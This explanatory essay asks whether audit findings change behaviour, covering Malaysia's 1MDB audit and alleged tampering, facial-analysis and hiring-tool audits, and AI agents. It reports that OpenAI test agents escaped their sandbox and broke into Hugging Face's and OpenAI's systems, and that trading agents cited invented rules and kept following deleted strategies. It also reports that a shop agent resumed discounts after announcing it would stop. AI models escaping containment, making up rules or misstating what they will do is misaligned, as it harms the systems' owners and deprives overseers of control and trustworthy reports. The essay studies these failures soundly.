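The experiments and the surveys can't be combined into one estimate of how well audits work, because they measure different things. Avis and colleagues count corrupt acts, Olken measures missing money, and the surveys record what officials believe about their own organisations. Even if every official in a survey said that an audit had led to changes, the changes might be trivial. An 8% fall in corrupt acts could come from a few mayors who changed a great deal or from many who changed slightly.

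The settings also differ in whether officials know they are doing wrong. A mayor who takes a bribe knows it is wrong and hopes nobody finds out. The main problem is detection, which an audit makes more likely. Ministry officials with a badly designed training scheme may sincerely think it is good. Auditors then have to persuade them, and fear of exposure may make the officials defend the scheme harder. Conditions that help with persuasion, such as auditors who explain themselves and listen, might do little to stop theft.

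A survey would also be nearly useless for detecting fraud in Indonesian villages, because a village head who bought less gravel than he claimed would hardly have admitted it on a questionnaire. Engineers' physical measurements cannot show how much a Norwegian ministry's decisions have improved.

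## Malaysia's 1MDB fund: findings that accused the people in charge

The central government auditors in Brazil and Indonesia investigated local officials, who had no power over them. In 2015, Malaysia's Auditor-General examined 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund owned by the finance ministry. The fund's most important decisions needed the written consent of the prime minister, Najib Razak, who was also finance minister.

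1MDB began in 2009 as a sovereign wealth fund for the oil-producing state of Terengganu, and the federal government took it over the same year. It borrowed most of its money. The US Department of Justice later alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion from it. Malaysian courts found that some of the money reached Najib's bank accounts. Low Taek Jho, a financier who had advised the original Terengganu fund, became a fugitive.

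### An audit with an unusual route

After a run of bad press about the fund, Malaysia's public accounts committee wrote to the National Audit Department on 27 February 2015, asking it to examine five matters, including the fund's changes of accounting firm. On 4 March the Cabinet ordered the department to verify the fund's accounts and report to the committee. These dates come from the committee's 2016 report on how the fund was run, *Kawalan Pengurusan Tadbir Urus 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB)*.

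Normally the Auditor-General's report goes to Parliament first and becomes public, and the committee then picks topics from it. Under the Cabinet's order, the 1MDB audit went straight to the committee, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Media Statement Regarding Presentation of the Auditor-General's Final Audit Report on 1MDB* (2016) explains, so the public had no automatic right to see it.

The fund withheld its foreign bank statements and its latest management accounts, and the auditors could not get into its computers. According to Jabatan Audit Negara's audit report, *Laporan Pengauditan*, this seriously limited the auditors' ability to confirm the fund's true position.

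They still found that the fund had agreed within eight days, without a detailed assessment, to put $1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a private oil company. Without its board's approval, the fund paid $700 million of that into another company's account. In 2012 it entrusted investments with a stated value of $2.3 billion to a Cayman Islands firm that was a month old and had no fund manager's licence. It also borrowed $3.5 billion to buy power stations and for other purposes, and paid $1.4 billion of this to a company called Aabar Investments PJS Limited as a "security deposit". The managers never told the board that they had agreed to the deposit.

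### What came out of the report

In November 2018, after a change of government, a new Auditor-General, Madinah Mohamad, published a chronology of changes to the audit report (Malay Mail, 2018).

| Date in 2016 | Who was involved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Najib, the government's chief secretary and the then Auditor-General, Ambrin Buang | Najib ordered the removal of two paragraphs, covering the fund's 2014 accounts and a recommendation that the authorities investigate it fully |
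| 24 February | 1MDB's chief executive, Arul Kanda, with officials from the finance ministry and the attorney general's office | They decided to remove or amend more paragraphs |
| 25 February | Najib and Arul Kanda, at the chief secretary's office | The auditors received orders to remove more findings |
| 26 February | Najib's private secretary | He ordered the removal of a paragraph on Low's presence at a board meeting |
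| 1 March | The chief secretary and Arul Kanda | They went through the report page by page and made more changes |

Audited bodies can normally comment on a draft, but according to Madinah, the head of the fund helped edit the findings, and the man who could replace him gave orders. The secretary said the reference to Low attending a 1MDB board meeting was cut to stop the opposition exploiting it. The committee's report still lists Low as an adviser to the Terengganu fund in 2009, which is much less damaging.

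The cut on 22 February matters most for anyone counting recommendations, because it removed a recommendation for a full investigation before the committee saw it. The committee could not endorse that recommendation, the government never had to accept or refuse it, and no implementation rate would include it.

Ambrin rejected this account in October 2018, saying he had had full control over the report. The committee's former chair, Hasan Arifin, also denied any tampering (Free Malaysia Today, *Ex-PAC chief, former auditor-general deny 1MDB report was tampered with*, 2018). Prosecutors charged Najib with abusing his position to have the report changed, and Arul Kanda with helping him. The High Court acquitted both in March 2023 without asking for their defence, because the prosecution had not established a basic case (Astro Awani, *1MDB audit tampering case*, 2023). The prosecutors appealed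 but missed the deadline for their supporting petition, and the Court of Appeal struck the case out that September (The Borneo Post, *Najib, Arul Kanda remain free in 1MDB audit case*, 2023).

The acquittal means that nobody has proved a crime. But even if Ambrin agreed freely to the cuts, the committee received a weaker report than his staff had written.

### A new chair and an official secret

The committee heard the auditors' interim findings on 9 and 10 July 2015. Later that month Najib reshuffled his Cabinet, replaced the attorney general and made the committee's chair, Nur Jazlan Mohamed, a deputy minister, so he had to leave the committee. These changes interrupted the questioning of witnesses. According to the committee's list of hearings, it questioned the finance ministry and one of the fund's accounting firms on 17 June, and its next witness appeared on 25 November.

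Hasan, from Najib's own party, took over. *The Practice of Public Accounts Committee in the Parliament of Malaysia* (Padlee, 2021) explains that the prime minister appoints the chair through a motion in the lower house, and cites earlier research that raised concerns about former chairs becoming ministers. Promoting an able backbencher is ordinary politics, so the reshuffle does not by itself prove that Najib meant to obstruct the inquiry. But he could stop the inquiry for months without breaking any rule. In January 2016 the new attorney general cleared Najib over the money in his accounts and told the anti-corruption agency to close its files.

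Ambrin classified the final audit report as an official secret. He told a court that he did so because the interim report had leaked in July 2015, possibly from the committee's own secretariat (Malay Mail, 2019). The leak was a real problem, but he was using a power the prime minister had given him, according to The Sun's *1MDB audit report classified as confidential after leakage, court told*. An opposition MP, Rafizi Ramli, received an 18-month prison sentence for possessing and disclosing part of the report. Amnesty International urged the authorities to quash the sentence.

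In March 2016 Hasan said that the audit report's secrecy would end once the committee had presented its own report to Parliament, and that "the people do not have to worry". The committee presented its report on 7 April without the audit report (The Edge, *PAC wants ex-1MDB CEO investigated, says board failed its duty*, 2016), and the audit stayed secret for two more years.

### What the committee recommended

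The committee's nine government and five opposition members unanimously agreed on a critical report. It showed that the fund's debts had grown from 5 billion ringgit in 2009 to 50 billion (about $13 billion) in January 2016, and that the fund was borrowing to pay the interest. Managers had repeatedly ignored the board or acted before getting its approval. They had also misled it, for example by describing PetroSaudi as a company owned by the Saudi king and government.

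The committee asked the police and other agencies to investigate the former chief executive, Shahrol Halmi, and other managers. It also wanted the government to abolish the fund's advisory board, which Najib chaired, and Article 117, which required his written consent. It recommended changing every mention of the prime minister in the fund's articles to "finance minister" and transferring the fund's subsidiaries and land to the finance ministry's holding company.

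These reforms would have been sensible in most governments, since they would have brought 1MDB into line with other state companies. But if Malaysia's government had carried them out the next day, its implementation rate would have looked excellent and Najib would still have controlled the fund, because he was the finance minister.

The quickest visible consequence of the inquiry was that the fund's directors offered to resign the same day (Astro Awani's *PAC report* (2016)). The committee had blamed them, with good reason, for supervising the managers badly, but the managers had also partly deceived them. The auditors also found that the board told managers nine times between May 2013 and August 2014 to plan for or start cashing in the Cayman investments, and that the managers took no prompt action.

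*Malaysia Parliament Group Slams State Fund Board for 1MDB Scandal* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016) reported that the committee "stopped short of implicating" Najib. He treated that as a vindication and said the report showed that 42 billion ringgit was not missing from the fund, contrary to his rival Mahathir Mohamad's claim, while his deputy agreed that the authorities must investigate Shahrol (The Edge). A government can therefore welcome a critical report if its recommendations target only people below the person in charge.

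In July 2016 the US Department of Justice sued to seize more than $1 billion in assets that it said had been bought with 1MDB's money. The next month Hasan refused to reopen the inquiry. In *Press Statement by Hon. Dato' Hasan Arifin* (Arifin, 2016), he noted that all the members had agreed the report and said enforcement agencies should act on it. Padlee argues that a chair's party matters little, because no chair can alone decide what a report says. But she notes that the chair sets the agenda, in consultation with the other members and the Auditor-General, and in this case much depended on whether the committee reopened the inquiry.

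### After the 2018 election

Najib's coalition lost the election of 9 May 2018. The new government declassified the audit report within days, and that year the unaltered version went to the police and the anti-corruption agency, according to Malaysiakini. Wong Kah Woh, then the committee's deputy chair, told Parliament that "luckily, there was a change of government" and that the public could learn what had happened only after that (Malay Mail).

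Courts convicted Najib in two other cases. In the first, which concerned the former 1MDB subsidiary SRC International, he was sentenced to 12 years in prison. He began serving the sentence in August 2022, after his final appeal failed, and a pardons board later halved it. In the main 1MDB trial, the High Court convicted him in December 2025 of abuse of power and money laundering and sentenced him to 15 years.

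Malaysia also recovered some of the money. Goldman Sachs, the American bank that had arranged the fund's bonds, agreed in 2020 to pay Malaysia $2.5 billion and guaranteed that the country would recover at least $1.4 billion more in assets. By August 2021 the United States had returned about $1.2 billion.

The audit and the committee account for only a small part of this. Newspapers had raised doubts about 1MDB before the committee asked for an audit. In July 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that nearly $700 million had reached accounts believed to be Najib's. Its evidence came from Malaysian investigators, so domestic inquiries did matter, but through a leak to a foreign newspaper rather than through Parliament. American prosecutors could also follow dollar payments through US banks, which the auditors could not do without foreign bank statements. The auditors had recorded the $1.4 billion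 paid to Aabar. The prosecutors alleged that this company had only copied the name of an Abu Dhabi state firm's subsidiary, and traced where its money went.

Some of what the audit covered later mattered in court. Its chapter on SRC describes how the company borrowed 2 billion ringgit from a public pension fund with a government guarantee, and approved a $45.5 million coal investment in Mongolia with no evidence of a feasibility study. These were useful leads, but in 2016 the officials who could have followed them worked for Najib's government.

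### The committee's ordinary recommendations

Malaysian agencies respond much better when the committee examines a subject such as a subsidy or an unused marina. In *Assessing the Impact of Public Accounts Committee (PAC) Reports on Government Accountability*, Abu, Zazili and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 committee reports from 2019 to 2022, covering 55 agencies and 104 issues.

| Government's response | Issues | Share |
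|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 68 | 65% |
| Action agreed but not yet taken | 29 | 28% |
| No response disclosed | 7 | 7% |

Abu and colleagues emphasise a response rate of over 90%, which counts promises as well as actions because it combines the first two rows. The 65% is more useful, but it relies on the agencies' own reports, and in Australia such reports overstated progress. Some of the 29 promises were recent and may since have been kept.

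The comparison with 1MDB is loose, because the committee had changed by then. Agencies' reports on how they had acted on its recommendations became public only after the 2018 election. The committee also introduced meetings at which agencies report on their responses, and from August 2018 its chairs came from the opposition. Still, the first opposition chair left after four months to join a governing party, and the second became a minister in March 2020.

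Even so, the difference in subject matter probably explains more than the reforms do. An official whom the committee criticises for unused marinas can study the problem, write a new policy and keep his job. Abu and colleagues class 34 issues as internal management, of which four concerned political interference and two concerned ministers abusing their power. They do not report how many of those six the government acted on, which would be the best available comparison with 1MDB. A high rate of action on the other issues is weak evidence of what happens when the person who has to act is also the person accused.

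### What the record was worth

The audit arguably worked, though slowly. The auditors identified the right transactions while the fund was still operating, and the committee put many of them on the public record. Madinah could reconstruct who had asked for each deletion and on which day, and the department still had the unaltered text to give investigators. If the auditors had waited for a friendlier government before starting, documents would have disappeared and memories would have faded.

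This is a good argument for auditing a fund even when its controllers will ignore the result, but a weaker argument that findings alone hold those controllers to account. The tampering case, which depended most directly on the department's records, ended in acquittal, and the convictions came in cases about where the money went. The audit could also do little to help voters remove Najib, because Malaysia's government released it only after the election. In Brazil, voters punished corrupt mayors when they could read the audit before voting. Malaysians knew about the scandal from the press and the American lawsuits, but they also resented a new sales tax, so the election does not show how much 1MDB affected their votes.

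During this delay of two years between the committee's report and the election, interest accumulated on the fund's debts, and the people implicated by the evidence had time to move money and prepare a defence. The findings could stay on file, but nothing in the audit system ensured that anyone willing to use them would ever take office. Najib's coalition had governed since independence in 1957, so an official deleting a paragraph in February 2016 had little reason to expect that anyone would ask to see the earlier draft.

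## Published audits of AI systems and how their owners responded

Malaysia's auditors had a Cabinet order supporting their request for the fund's records. Outsiders who examine a company's AI system usually have no such authority, and the company has no duty to answer them. When outsiders published findings about facial analysis software, automated hiring tools and OpenAI's agents, the owners faced little or no penalty. Any owner that made changes must have had another reason, such as competition, reputation, fear of regulation or concern about the fault itself.

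### Gender Shades

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial services that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, sold the services. Buolamwini and Gebru tested them on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They needed no help from the companies, because any customer could submit a photograph and see the result. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

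Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller American firm Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). These are the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Service | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
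| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. By then, Amazon's error rate was about 20 times Microsoft's. This comparison is imperfect because the first audit did not measure Amazon or Kairos, which may have been improving from higher error rates. But all three named companies reduced the same error within a few months of reading about it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

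Amazon disputed the 2019 results, partly on the grounds that the researchers had not used its latest version, but then released an update. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly compared them, so companies may fix only the problems that auditors publish. Unlike Brazilian mayors, these companies had a good idea of what the next audit would test.

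*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits outside scrutiny in this case with producing fairer AI. It also describes how independent researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the bias and stopped using the software for most image previews. The gender error rates did become fairer, but people also had other objections to these products.

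IBM's chief executive told Congress in June 2020 that the company no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Amazon suspended police use of its product that month and later made the suspension indefinite. The protests against police violence after the murder of George Floyd probably explain the timing better than an audit from two years before. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features that guess a person's gender, age and emotions. Its error rate for darker-skinned women had been 1.5% four years earlier, so accuracy was no longer the main objection. Critics were by then asking whether software should guess these things at all, however accurately.

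Competition and reputation best explain the quick repairs of 2018. The audit ranked rival products on a single number that any customer could understand, and no federal law set a standard the companies had to meet. Concern about the fault may also have played a part, since engineers who had tested mainly on lighter-skinned faces might not have known about it. The repair was also cheap and did not require the companies to sell less, which helped. IBM and Amazon gave up sales only when the products became more politically damaging.

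### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried to make such audits routine with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or recommends people for jobs. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates.

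The auditor, who must be independent, calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category. This is the rate at which the tool selects people in that category, divided by the rate for the most favoured category. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city can fine employers for not publishing an audit, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool without breaking this law.

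Under the rules, auditors also decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. More importantly, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found bias audits from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some do not use the tools it covers and others may have concluded that a human makes the real decision. An outsider cannot tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

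Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really produce such even results, but employers with lower ratios had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the chance of a fine for publishing nothing was small.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. He also criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.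 According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones.

In his newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DiNapoli wrote that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they could hardly complain. A rejected applicant, unlike a losing bidder for a US government contract, usually has neither evidence for a complaint nor a reason to suspect the software.

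The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, which would push the department to look for violations itself. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department committed to adopting most of them, so those count as accepted rather than implemented.

Law firms and consultants, which sell compliance advice, told employers to expect stricter enforcement. This may have frightened some employers into complying, but nobody has repeated the search of 391 employers to see whether more audits appeared. Employers may have more to fear from other laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, while New York's law only requires employers to measure and disclose.

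The Comptroller has also audited the city government's own use of AI. In a September 2026 report, he criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson said that the city was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That count does not address the criticism, because it also relies on the agencies' own reports. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how such tools affect employees, from which the city may eventually learn more than it does from employers' own postings.

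Employers here faced little pressure from competition or reputation. Applicants rarely choose an employer by its impact ratios, and too few ratios were published for a newspaper to rank employers the way Buolamwini and Gebru had ranked the software companies.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Within days other AI executives were asking for details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of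 OpenAI attack* reports.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. The same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI had let the three work at its headquarters for six days in total and given them more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did.

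OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine, ending on 13 July, whereas an audit office chooses its own subject. Those dates excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought this intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It disclosed all these terms and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

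METR also admitted that its judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by the worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting researchers in, though it stands by its conclusions. British observers have had a similar worry about the National Audit Office and its relationships with ministries, but an audit office can return the next year without an invitation, which METR could not do.

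The investigation also excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, so it produced no list of recommendations to follow up. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had separately asked all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally through independent researchers.

### Two pauses and a recurrence

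OpenAI took its most expensive step before the reports came out. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Publication of METR's report therefore cannot have caused the pause, but the researchers had already given OpenAI two earlier versions, so their private findings might have contributed.

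OpenAI had another reason to pause. It had found that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the July incident, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Its safety policy committed it to pausing at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

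In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, OpenAI said that its largest run was still on hold and listed its changes. It isolated its test environments more strictly and extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which suggests that the company is serious about the change. It also admits that one of its teams noticed warning signs in late May, but the people handling a security problem in early July did not understand their significance. It has since written clearer rules on who must hear about such signs and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

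These changes did not prevent a smaller failure about a month later. On the weekend of 19 September an agent in training got online again and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts.

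OpenAI disclosed the failure on 25 September and paused tool-use training for its most capable models. The improvements made after July had proved insufficient, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses and fixing what they found. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company deserves credit for looking for these cases and telling those affected.

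Outsiders still cannot confirm most of the repairs. METR and Redwood separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Australian departments often overstated what they had fixed, and nobody has measured how often AI companies do so.

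### Why OpenAI acted

Several pressures coincided, so no one can say how much the published findings contributed. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that on 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he relied on METR's findings about the scale of the attack and complained that METR's researchers had been unable to question the main model involved. Hawley used METR's report somewhat as the Public Accounts Committee uses a National Audit Office report, though OpenAI had no formal duty to respond to METR's findings.

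Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. The company replied to him and another senator by pointing to its published report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies. Both Senate inquiries came between the August and September pauses, so they might help explain only the September one.

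OpenAI's customers had less obvious reason to press it over the July incident, because the company said the incident had not affected their data or the products they used. Hugging Face had more reason and made its demands publicly, which threatened OpenAI's reputation with the developers who use both companies' services.

OpenAI had a reason not to stop for long, because a company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and that both companies had slowed some work but neither was stopping. OpenAI still paused twice in two months, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

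OpenAI also had an unusually direct interest in fixing the fault, because its agents had broken into its own systems and exposed some of its internal data. The makers of facial analysis software, by contrast, did not suffer when it misjudged a stranger's photograph, and employers may never notice when a tool rejects a good applicant. OpenAI would have had to fix the problem even if METR had never visited, and the outside researchers probably had more influence on how much the public learned than on whether OpenAI acted.

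## Whether findings alone would change an autonomous fund manager or the people in charge of it

OpenAI could repair its agents itself because it had built them. In a public investment fund with an autonomous manager, a software company would probably supply the AI model, the fund's engineers would connect it to the markets, the board would write its instructions and a ministry would set the mandate. An audit finding could change how the fund invests only if it reached someone able and willing to make the change. Whether findings would change the AI system is therefore a separate question from whether they would change its human principals, the people who appoint, instruct and can replace it.

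### How far public funds have gone

As of March 2026, Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, had not let AI make investment decisions, because the tools still made errors. According to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026), about half of its 700 employees wrote their own tools with Anthropic's Claude models, mostly to gather information. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expected the fund to eventually let agents make some limited decisions while staff monitored them. The fund already used AI to analyse when to trade, which lowered its transaction costs.

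AI also affects what the fund owns. Sky News Arabia's *صندوق الثروة النرويجي*, an Arabic report based on the fund's own account, reports that the fund's AI tools flag companies that may have links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours of a new investment. Staff review the results before anyone makes a decision, and the fund says it has sold some holdings before the wider market reacted.

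Other funds seem similarly cautious. Invesco, an asset management company, interviewed senior staff at 90 sovereign wealth funds and 54 central banks for its 2026 survey. Invesco's *AI in sovereign portfolios* reports that, by their own account, these institutions use AI for efficiency and decision support and keep the most sensitive parts of investing under tighter control.

Kazakhstan has gone further, at least formally. In October 2025 its state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with a vote. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance questions. It first took part on 17 October, at a board meeting chaired by the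 prime minister on the fund's results for the year so far, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

SKAI is closer to a principal than to a fund manager, because it sits on the board that oversees the fund. It also runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies, so calling it independent overstates its separation from the fund. SKAI learned from 17 years of board decisions, so it might well repeat any board habits that auditors criticised.

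None of these funds lets an AI system invest without human approval. The evidence on how an autonomous manager would respond to criticism comes from much smaller experiments, in which AI agents ran shops or traded cryptocurrency.

### Changing the instructions

The most obvious response to a finding is to give the manager new instructions, but who can do this depends on the rule. The finance ministry sets the benchmark index that the Norwegian fund follows, so only the ministry could change that part of the mandate. A board could usually change narrower rules itself.

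*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly close, small-scale counterpart to an autonomous fund manager. In February and March 2026, 3,505 people put real cryptocurrency into accounts that AI agents traded for 21 days. The owners could write instructions, adjust five settings, pause the agent and withdraw idle money, but could not choose a trade.

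The settings worked fairly well. Agents traded in 2.8% of their turns at the lowest activity setting and in 16.8% at the highest. The effect of written guidance was harder to predict. In tests before the launch, a sentence saying that every trade cost 2.3% in fees appeared in 3% of the agents' recorded reasoning when it was in the eighth paragraph of their instructions. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, the share rose to 74%. The phrase "allocate up to 33%" led some agents to treat 33% as a target and keep trading to reach it. A board that responds to a finding by adding a paragraph to the agents' instructions therefore cannot know the effect until somebody tests it.

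Testing can solve such problems. At one stage the agents cited invented rules in 57% of their decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that resembled laws and told the agents that earlier decisions were not precedents. But the developers needed 24 versions of the instructions over about three weeks, and a fund that edited its instructions once after an audit might make things worse.

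Barton and colleagues studied their own product, running on a single AI model in a market for speculative tokens. They used another AI model to classify the agents' reasoning. Their test results are good evidence that small changes in wording can matter a lot, but the percentages would probably differ in other markets or with other models.

### Correcting what the manager remembers

An agent that works for weeks keeps written notes because its full history is too long for the model to process at once. These notes can override a new instruction. After an audit finding, the fund's engineers would have to correct the notes, unless the autonomous manager reliably did so itself.

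In 2025 Anthropic put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The employee's advice resembled an audit finding more than a change of mandate, because the employee had no authority over the shop and nobody rewrote the agent's instructions. An auditor who took the announcement as proof of implementation would have been wrong within days. However, this is a single incident with a model that is now old, and Anthropic blamed many of the shop's mistakes on poor memory and missing tools. Agents running a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (2025) had shown a similar weakness, as their performance often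 deteriorated over long periods even though each task was simple.

Removing an instruction does not always end its influence. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed a group of agents that traded from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that no longer appeared in its instructions, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. A board could truthfully show auditors that it had deleted a bad rule while the fund kept following it.

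### Retraining, replacement and hard limits

Retraining changes the model itself, so the correction does not depend on notes or on the wording of an instruction. Usually only the model's developer can do it, and a developer with many customers may not want to alter a model because of one fund's audit. A fund with the means could train the model on its own trading records, but it would have to remove the decisions the auditors criticised, or the model might learn to repeat them. Barton and colleagues retrained a model on 41,203 recorded turns from their platform and report that its score on their own test improved from 119 to 96 (lower is better). They call the result early, and nobody outside their group has validated it.

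The board can also replace the manager, as it would dismiss a human one, but this might change less than it appears to. Barton and colleagues gave three leading models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another. The test used frozen snapshots of the market, so it does not predict live results. But if a fault came from the fund's own settings or order rules, a new model would inherit it, and replacing the manager would not fix it.

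A hard limit does not rely on the model, because the fund's engineers build it into the trading system. The system checks every order before it reaches the market and rejects any that break the rule. In the 21-day event, it rejected trades above a maximum size or in unapproved tokens. The agents could not withdraw money or change their own settings.

Hard limits did better than instructions in the later group of agents. The developers had asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close a position. Agents that wrote out this calculation took positions of the same size as the other agents, but 5.8% of their positions ended in a forced sale, compared with 1.2% of the other agents' positions. Barton and colleagues estimate that an automatic rule for closing positions would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position,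 which would not have made the agents profitable. The mechanism was also unreliable, because a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective order over one 48-hour period.

A correction may also push the same behaviour somewhere else. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the next phase of the shop experiment, the company appointed a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's boss. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so a fund should not treat a second copy of its manager as an independent check.

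Anthropic thought that forcing the shopkeeper to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, helped much more than the boss did. The company had also introduced newer models and better tools, and the employees, who had been testing the shop partly for fun, were growing tired of asking for discounts. So the shop's improvement cannot be credited to any single change.

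### If the manager reads the audit report

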